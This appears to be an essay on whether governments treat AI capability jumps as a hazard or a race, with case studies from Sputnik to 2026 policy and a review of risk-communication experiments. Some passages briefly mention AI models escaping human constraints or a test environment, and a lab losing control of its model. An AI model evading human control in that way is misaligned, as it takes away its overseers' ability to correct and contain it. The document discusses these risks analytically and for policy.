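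Donald Michael, a social scientist who reviewed the available polls in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1960, found much less public alarm about Sputnik than politicians and the press had assumed, or than popular histories often describe. In a quick Gallup survey in Washington and Chicago, respondents split roughly evenly on whether the satellite had seriously damaged American prestige. President Eisenhower was fairly calm too, partly because secret reconnaissance flights had given him a better idea of Soviet strength than his critics had.

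Politicians and commentators reacted to Sputnik more strongly than the public did. The physicist Edward Teller compared the launch to Pearl Harbor on television. George Reedy, an aide to Senate majority leader Lyndon Johnson, told Johnson in a memo that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. Johnson opened hearings in late November. The early polls were patchy, and public worry may have grown after an American rocket exploded on its launch pad in December. But Johnson's staff saw the political opportunity within two weeks of the launch, without waiting for the public to become frightened.

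In 1958, the year after Sputnik, the United States created the defence research agency ARPA and the space agency NASA. Congress more than doubled the budget of the National Science Foundation, to $134 million, and passed the National Defense Education Act, which authorised about $1 billion over four years for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass such laws for years, and Sputnik let them present the aid as a defence measure.

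Governments also treated space as a shared hazard, but more slowly. The United Nations set up a committee on the peaceful uses of space in December 1958, and the treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit followed in 1967, almost ten years after the launch of Sputnik.

### AlphaGo and China's national plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later popularised the idea that AlphaGo was China's "Sputnik moment", and many accounts now treat the match as the cause of the plan.

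Two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* in 2017 that the match against Lee had affected officials much as Sputnik had affected Americans. But officials were already interested in AI before the match. In July 2015, eight months earlier, the State Council had made AI one of 11 areas in its "Internet Plus" programme. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, probably too soon for the match to have inspired much of it.

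AlphaGo's second famous victory, over the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, is even less likely to have caused China's national AI plan. The plan came out eight weeks later, but the science minister, Wan Gang, had already announced in March that officials were drafting it. Chinese planners also had a foreign strategy to study in the AI reports that the American government published in October 2016. The first match may well have made AI more urgent to senior leaders and helped its advocates win money, but it did not create the policy.

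South Korea is a better example of a quick response. Two days after Lee Sedol's last game against AlphaGo, its government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) of AI funding over five years, and President Park Geun-hye spoke of an "AlphaGo shock". Britain, where AlphaGo's developer DeepMind is based, announced nothing comparable, though the technical achievement was the same.

### DeepSeek and a policy already under way

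On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on several tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, the American chip maker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day fall for any company.

Investors were reacting partly to old news. Many reports said DeepSeek had trained its model for less than $6 million, but that figure came from a December paper on an earlier model, V3. The figure covered only the final training run and, as noted in the paper, left out earlier research and experiments. As in the triclosan chains, people passed on the figure more often than the caveat.

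DeepSeek's R1 gave the Trump administration a good argument for a policy it had already chosen. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the day R1 came out, and he ordered an AI action plan three days later, before the market fell. He called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published the action plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

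Other authorities treated the same model as a hazard. Italy's data-protection regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data within days of the market fall, and Australia and Taiwan barred the company's products from government devices. The United States responded as if to both a hazard and a race. Members of Congress proposed a similar ban for federal devices, and in April the administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. It reversed that decision in July.

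### The two readings in late 2026

Trump continued to treat AI mainly as a race after the insider warnings of September 2026. On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, he told reporters in Ireland that America was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that there could be "guardrails" but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Less than two weeks later, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

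At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News agencies differed on what he said next about regulation. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, from the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports that he opposed "globalist" regulation, which could leave room for strict American rules that the IANS wording would exclude. A foreign ministry could therefore have understood the American position differently depending on which agency it read.

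The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and China's record of the meeting gives little more detail (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Days earlier the US government had tightened limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including remote access through other countries (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

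China's official statements also treated AI as both a hazard and a race. In September Beijing had dismissed what it saw as American "fearmongering" about AI destroying humanity, according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times. Two months later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much darker essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) by 青原 (Qing Yuan). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI progress, might even threaten human survival. But Qing Yuan also attacked unnamed countries for imposing export controls and treating everything about AI as a security matter and, as jacquesthibs points out, did not call for slowing down. At the Shenzhen meeting Xi asked for coordination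 on the risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

Britain most clearly treated the jump as a hazard. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems could build their successors without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the warning drew on a briefing from the AI Security Institute, which found "significant limitations"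 in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

A week before Burnham spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also repeated a call for talks on a separate, legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

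On 9 November, six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed France's Paris Call. The text, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone and promises a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Call contains no shared risk limits. The signatories include three of the leading American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions. China, Britain, Google and Meta did not sign either.

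The table separates what these steps announced from what they required anyone to do.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Practical force |
|---|---|---|
| 26 September | US–China channel for AI incidents | An agreement to set one up |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Voluntary; the Dutch government published it as a "diplomatic statement" |
| 16 November | Tighter US limits on Chinese access to chips | Restricts what companies may sell or rent out |
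| 19 November | Humans to take part in military AI decisions | An understanding between two leaders, as Bessent described it |
| 23 November | Guterres's one-year appeal | A request to member states |
| 30 November | Manchester Compact | A proposal for 2027 |
| 30 November | British cybersecurity bill, with reports of serious attacks due within 24 hours | None until Parliament passes it |

The Dutch label comes from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Of these steps, only the chip restrictions directly limited what companies could do in November, and they were part of the race. Britain also budgeted another £500 million for testing advanced AI and strengthening cyber defences. The statements may still lead to binding rules, as early UN work on space eventually did.

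### What decides between the readings

The builder's nationality is the simplest clue to whether a government will treat an advance as a hazard or a race, though not a decisive one. Sputnik and R1 came from rivals, and American leaders mostly took them as reasons to compete. When an American company announced Mythos Preview, American financial regulators met banks to discuss their defences. Britain and France have less chance of winning a race against the United States and China, so they give up less by supporting shared limits. But Trump used the Chinese threat to argue against slowing American companies, and *Qiushi* published its warning when the strongest public models were American.

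Harm that crosses borders can support treating AI as a hazard that calls for cooperation or as a race, depending on whether officials think of the harm as coming from the technology or from an enemy. 青原 describes AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities and concludes that no country can manage such risks alone. Bessent, also talking about cyberattacks, concluded that America must stay ahead.

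Ministries tend to use the tools they already have. Italy's privacy regulator saw a privacy problem in DeepSeek, while American trade officials could restrict chips. China's science ministry helped lead the 2017 plan, which was mainly about development. During the alarm of September 2026, the minister of state security wrote his own essay. The order of events can be misleading, however, because a president who already sees a race may choose which department responds first.

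In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely separately, and that a "policy window" opens when the three come together. Advocates with a ready-made proposal can then attach it to the new problem before attention moves on. This explanation fits the American education act of 1958, Trump's use of DeepSeek, and Germany's return to an existing nuclear exit after Fukushima.

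Kingdon's argument may also explain the table. The United States has had export controls on advanced chips since 2022, so officials who want to hold back a rival can extend an existing rule. Officials who want an international limit on dangerous models must first agree on what to measure, who inspects and what happens to a country that refuses. Britain's AI Security Institute was still due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December. When governments have to act quickly, it is easier to respond to a race because more of the tools for doing so already exist.

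*Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes "securitisation", in which a leader presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something an audience values. If the audience accepts this, the leader can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow. Both readings of AI can work this way, with the nation in danger in the race reading and humanity in the hazard reading. Wæver generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics, because emergency language tends to shut down debate and put security agencies in charge. 青原 made a similar complaint about other countries in an essay that also warned of a threat to human survival.

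These cases are too few to show how much each influence matters, but they suggest that officials seldom base their response on the disclosure alone.

### Is the race reading right?

A serious argument for racing is that if a rival will build a dangerous system anyway, a country that stops alone gives up its lead without removing the danger. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the association AI Safety Connect, told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that countries have little reason to slow down alone if one competitor remains unconstrained. But he concluded that the United States and China should agree on common limits, beginning with monitoring and responding to incidents.

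A lead could also give a team time for caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, explores this with a simple mathematical model. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, both know this, and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The weaker team takes no precautions, since that is its only chance of winning. The leader can take a precaution level of just under 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 70%. With a lead of only 0.1, it would be about 90%.

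In this model, a bigger lead makes the winner safer, which supports treating a capability jump as a race. But the leader is only as cautious as its lead allows, and a second team that races to catch up takes away its room for caution. Teams in the model also take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so disclosures can increase the danger. The leader could take more care if both teams found a rival's safe victory acceptable. The model's percentages are only illustrations, because real governments can negotiate and inspect, while the teams in the model can't.

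After Sputnik, many American politicians believed in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. The United States was in fact ahead. By September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, far fewer than the hundreds it had once forecast. Officials who judge a rival's AI from a few test results could make the same mistake and build up their own capabilities in response, and the rival would see the build-up without knowing the reason for it.

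Holding a rival back can also push it to become independent. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips that America still allows it to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. A lead also offers little protection if the leading country loses control of its own model.

In mid-September, Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a major incident. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on eleven days later is a small exception, and is close to the starting point Miailhe recommends. Its value depends on whether either government would use it to tell the other about a failure in its own best model, which a government in a race would want to hide.

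## Which communication choices change the response

A laboratory decides who announces its new model, when, in what words and with what evidence, though it can't decide whether governments will treat the model as a hazard or as a reason to race. Researchers have tested most of these choices, usually on news about chemical spills, vaccines or official statistics and only occasionally on news about AI.

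### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, used the formula risk = hazard + outrage to argue that communication choices matter. Hazard is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Outrage depends on whether people trust the authorities, have any control over what happens and feel that officials respect them. Neither term has a unit, so nobody can add them up. The formula amounts to a claim that experts count only hazard while the public responds largely to outrage.

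Sandman and colleagues tested the claim in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (1993) by giving New Jersey residents invented news stories. In the largest of the three experiments, 595 participants read about an industrial solvent spill. In one version, the state's environmental agency promised to test nearby wells and sent staff to explain the clean-up. In another, it refused to test, and a neighbour was furious. People who read about the unhelpful agency rated the risk about a quarter of a standard deviation higher. Readers were no more worried when the spill was described as about 100,000 times more dangerous, and extra technical detail made no difference either.

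These results support Sandman's ranking, but the effect was small, at a quarter of a standard deviation, and the agency's conduct did not significantly change people's willingness to pay $500 for a water test. An earlier experiment in the series produced a much bigger gap in perceived seriousness, 2.65 versus 4.96 on a six-point scale, but only with a spokesman who refused to name the chemicals because residents "probably wouldn't understand them anyway". Both experiments changed the neighbours' reactions along with the agency's behaviour, so readers may have been responding to either.

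If, as the 100,000-fold comparison suggests, a polite agency can keep people equally calm about a trivial spill and a serious one, then politeness reduces worry without helping people judge the danger more accurately. An AI company that followed Sandman's advice well could calm people about a model they ought to fear.

### Who speaks

Listeners have to judge whether a speaker knows the facts and would be honest about them. An AI company knows its own model best, but most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of such companies. An outside scientist usually knows less about the model and has less to gain from it.

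Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nearby nuclear plant. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, reduced trust far more than good news, such as a year without problems, increased it. If this holds for AI, a company can't make up for one concealed incident with a few well-handled announcements.

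Later tests partly support Slovic. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about GM food. But people also tend to believe news that fits what they already think. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust in the industry mattered, as did whether the news was good or bad.

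Trust can also recover faster than Slovic's argument suggests. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* uses Eurobarometer polls to show that British trust in the people who managed biotechnology fell between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002. The students in Slovic's study rated single imaginary events, while trust over several years also reflects long periods when nothing goes wrong. The imbalance seems real for individual news items, but it doesn't make a loss of trust permanent.

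In the experiments in *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, people judged sources that passed on threats to be more competent than other sources. A company that warns about its own model may therefore seem more skilled, even to people who doubt its honesty. On its own, the company will probably find it easier to convince people that its model is powerful than that it can be trusted with the model.

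### Disclosing first or being exposed

Trial lawyers call it "stealing thunder" when a side reveals its own bad news before its opponent can. The idea is that the side looks honest for volunteering a damaging fact that would seem to have been hidden if someone else revealed it.

*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) reports a main experiment in which 201 Canadian students read about an invented anti-corruption politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor. Some learned this from an official committee and others from the politician. In some versions he also explained why he was confessing or how his team had found the donation. When the researchers combined this experiment with five others, either explanation made the person confessing seem more trustworthy and credible, though no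 more expert. A laboratory that doesn't yet fully understand what its model can do could still benefit from explaining how it discovered the new capability and why it is disclosing it now.

Companies do not always benefit from disclosing bad news first. In three experiments in *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), doing so helped only companies that already had a poor reputation. *Weathering the crisis* found that it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the organisation was trying to persuade them. Many people distrust AI companies, so disclosing first might help them, but many also suspect these companies of using warnings as advertisements, which might weaken the effect. *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (Zhou and Shin) examined six pairs of real crises and suggested that the tactic may work differently in different cultures.

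Speaking early may also help governments leave less room for rumours. *Early COVID-19 Government Communication Is Associated With Reduced Interest in the QAnon Conspiracy Theory* found such a link for one conspiracy theory, though places whose governments spoke early may have differed in other ways.

Most of the experiments concern wrongdoing or a company's failures, so their results probably apply best when a laboratory has a failure to admit, such as an escape from a test environment. An ordinary capability jump may involve neither, but speaking first still allows the first reports to include the company's evidence. Anthropic lost some of that advantage when the press reported its unpublished post about Mythos more than a week before the official announcement.

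### Ranges and vague doubts

Scientists often worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. One text gave the number of unemployed people in Britain as 1,484,000. Some participants also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

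Across the four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 and in the source by 0.21. The size of the uncertainty mattered little. In a further test on the live BBC News website, 1,531 readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% about equally with and without a range of 3.7% to 4.1%.

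Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Their text said that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and the range was 10% to 34%. This wide range did not reduce trust in the source, while the vague sentence again did worse. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found that ranges also did little harm to trust when the figures were forecasts. However, Kerr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

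An AI laboratory can often follow this advice by replacing "the model may be able to break into networks" with the number of successes and attempts. But a numerical range covers only uncertainty about the number itself. The larger doubt is usually whether the test resembles the real world. A laboratory still has to state that doubt in words, and people may leave it out when they repeat the news. These experiments did not test how people react to that kind of caveat.

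### Threats and things to do

A frightening message can fail if people have no way to protect themselves. According to a theory the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who believe they can deal with a threat try to control the danger, while people who feel helpless try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

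An experiment from 1965 shows how much a plan can matter. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked and advice on fitting a visit into their day. About 28% of those with a plan got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without, and the more frightening booklets made little difference. Only about 60 students were in these groups, but later studies have generally found that fear works better when paired with a recommended action. Similarly, in the Chinese surveys from early 2020, belief in precautions predicted behaviour much better than perceived threat did.

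The stronger claim, that fear without a recommended action backfires, is less secure. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues covered experiments with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Messages that told people what to do worked better, but the review found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. Communicators should therefore watch for avoidance without assuming it will happen.

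Most of these experiments concerned health, where the recommended action is usually simple and protects the person who takes it. Many AI warnings give ordinary readers no such action to take. A laboratory could at least send separate messages to people who can act in different ways, such as a repair deadline for system administrators and a specific request to legislators. Otherwise, a burst of attention will probably be followed by very little action.

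### "Safer than driving"

Officials who want to put a small risk in perspective often compare it with driving. The comparison can annoy people even when it is accurate. Drivers choose to drive, benefit from it and believe they control the danger. Someone who lives near a chemical plant may have no such choice, benefit or sense of control, and can hear the comparison as a demand to accept one risk because they accept another.

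In 1988 Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic wrote a manual for managers of chemical plants that ranked types of risk comparison by how acceptable they expected the public to find them. Comparisons with the same risk at an earlier date or with an official standard came near the top, and comparisons with unrelated risks such as driving came at the bottom. Two years later, Emilie Roth and colleagues asked members of the public to rate 14 comparisons from the manual and found almost no relationship between the ratings and the ranking. The manual's defenders replied that calm volunteers might judge a comparison differently from angry neighbours. That is plausible, but the manual's advice, which is very common, still has little direct evidence behind it.

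The advice also makes sense for AI because nobody can count how often an unreleased model will cause a disaster. A company that called its model "safer than driving" would be comparing government counts of road deaths with a number it doesn't have. Comparing the model with the previous one on the same test avoids this problem.

Comparisons can also raise alarm. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites polls in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement that July and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. Neither group saw a version without pandemics and nuclear war, so the polls can't show how much of the agreement came from the comparison.

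### Letting outsiders check

If outsiders can test a claim, its credibility depends less on the reputation of the person making it. In Slovic's nuclear survey, the only positive event that raised trust substantially was giving a board of local citizens and environmentalists the legal power to close the plant. This may have raised trust more than a good safety record did because the board could do more than look at documents. The evidence is limited, since the respondents were students rating an imaginary event.

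The evidence from AI is limited to a few cases, mainly the contrast between two. Outside cryptographers assessed Anthropic's lattice results before publication, while independent results for Mythos Preview came only later. Outside checks probably shorten disputes about facts. They won't always calm people, since a competent checker sometimes confirms that the danger is real, and people may trust a checker whom the company chose and paid only as much as they trust the company.

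### Withholding a model: GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. The company published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Newspapers called it the AI that was too dangerous to release. Many researchers complained that the company was seeking publicity and that they couldn't check its claims.

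OpenAI had called its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model an experiment, and it released larger versions in May and August. That August, two recent computer-science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI released the original on 5 November and reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The danger may have been exaggerated, or nine months of warning may have given people time to prepare. Nobody can tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

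Withholding access to a model probably amplifies a risk signal, whether or not it improves safety. Scarcity may be one reason. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a theory that people consider information more important when it is hard to get, and the same could apply to a model. The case also suggests that withholding provides limited extra time when others can build the same model. People who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm may have taken the withholding of Mythos Preview in 2026 less seriously because of warning fatigue, but nobody has measured this.

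### Would frankness cause panic?

Disaster researchers have looked for mass panic since the 1950s and have seldom found it, though officials often cite the risk of panic as a reason to say little. The disaster sociologist Enrico Quarantelli concluded that wild flight was rare and that people usually tried to help one another. Delay is often a bigger problem than panic. When the World Trade Center was attacked in 2001, many people in the towers put off leaving while they gathered belongings or tried to find out what was happening.

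In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction. People were terrified, but a CDC analysis of tweets found that they were mostly trying to understand the alert, share it and check whether it was true. In later tweets, people complained that they had not known what to do. If warnings commonly cause panic, this one should have, since it was far more alarming than a frank account of a laboratory test.

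Bank runs are an important exception for AI. When customers fear that a bank will run out of money, each has a good reason to withdraw savings before the others do. On 9 March 2023, depositors tried to take $42 billion out of Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Research on fires and hurricanes is of little help in understanding this kind of run, which can happen without anyone behaving wildly. An announcement that a model can break into banks might cause one, so regulators have reason to prepare before the announcement. They have a weaker case for hiding hazards in general from the public. A company can withhold details that would help an attacker without hiding that a danger exists.

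### Experiments on messages about AI

Critics often argue that warnings about existential risk distract people from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All groups then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

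In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which every group considered more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such drop.

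This result is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't immediately make readers less worried about other things. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, it leaves open how such warnings affect institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. Institutions may be more easily distracted than readers, because a committee has limited time for hearings.

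The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that advises campaigners on language, wanted people to notice how AI can reproduce social bias. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data, then adding that AI has no human awareness or consciousness. In focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured, and the conversation moved to what humans can control.

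The FrameWorks Institute counts this as success, but the reassurance is hard to justify. A program can break into a hospital's network without being conscious, so the definition can relieve a fear without giving any evidence about the danger. The institute also found that the definition alone didn't seem enough to make people see that AI can be biased. The evidence is also getting old, since the institute ran its three large surveys, with 7,867 American adults in total, between July 2022 and March 2023, and held its focus groups that August. Most participants had little or no experience of the AI agents that people use now.

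Together, the two projects suggest that wording can modestly change what people believe about AI, at least for a few minutes, and that the direction of the change depends on what the speaker wants. Neither project tested an announcement of a real capability jump.

### Informing, calming and mobilising

A communicator may want to inform people, calm them or mobilise them, and success at one can mean failure at another. Informing succeeds when people's beliefs fit the evidence, even if they end up more frightened. Calming succeeds when worry falls, and mobilising when people act. FrameWorks Institute uses its definition to calm people about a takeover in order to mobilise them about bias. The numerical range in Kerr and colleagues' COVID-19 text, "between 10% and 34%", informs readers but may not suit a campaigner who needs a slogan.

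Officials benefit when the public stays calm, at least until one of their assurances proves wrong. Campaign groups gain members and donations when they mobilise people, and security agencies may gain larger budgets. The people at risk usually benefit most from accurate information, but they may also need to be mobilised if only a new law can protect them.

AI companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance. Alarm makes the product seem powerful, attracts investors and creates demand for defensive tools. It may also win support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. Reassurance keeps ordinary customers from leaving and gives legislators less reason to intervene. A company can send both messages on the same day, telling governments that its model is dangerous and businesses that it is safe to use. Both messages may be sincere and even correct, because they can concern different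 models or safeguards.

Readers can test a message about a model's danger by asking whether the speaker would have used the same words if the danger had been ten times greater. The speaker would still have said "We take safety extremely seriously", so that sentence tells readers nothing about the danger. "The model succeeded in three of ten attempts" is informative because the result would have been different.

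### One announcement in two versions

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into a common home router, the invented K4. Its chief executive might publish this after a newspaper has found out:

> Following press reports, we confirm that our new model has reached an unprecedented level of hacking skill. There is some uncertainty about how it would perform outside our tests. It is too powerful to release. Home users should not be alarmed, since the risk is far lower than that of driving to work.

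Or the company's head of security and the router's manufacturer might publish this together, before any leak:

> If you own a K4 router, switch on automatic updates today. In our tests, our new model broke into K4 routers in 12 of 40 attempts (30%, likely range 18% to 45%), compared with 2 of 40 for our previous model. We found this on Monday and are announcing it now because the repair is ready. A university team has repeated the tests and published its results. We will not release the model before 1 September.

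| Choice | First version | Second version | Evidence for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Chief executive alone | Head of security and manufacturer | Moderate that trust matters; little on this pairing |
| Timing | After exposure | Before exposure | Moderate; weaker if readers suspect a sales pitch |
| Uncertainty | Vague doubt | Numerical range | Strong for official statistics; untested for AI |
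| Action | None | Switch on updates | Strong in health; untested for AI |
| Comparison | Driving | Previous model | Weak; the main test found little support |
| Outside check | None | Repeated by a university | Weak; a student survey and a few cases |
| Access | Withheld with no date | Withheld until a stated date | Very weak; no direct test of giving a date |

The second version would probably worry K4 owners more than the first, which is appropriate because they have something to fix. It opens with the instruction because the laboratory chains lost most of their information in the first few retellings. The company could test both versions on a few hundred people before publishing either. It would need to measure how many understood the danger and updated their routers, because measuring only worry would favor the more soothing version.
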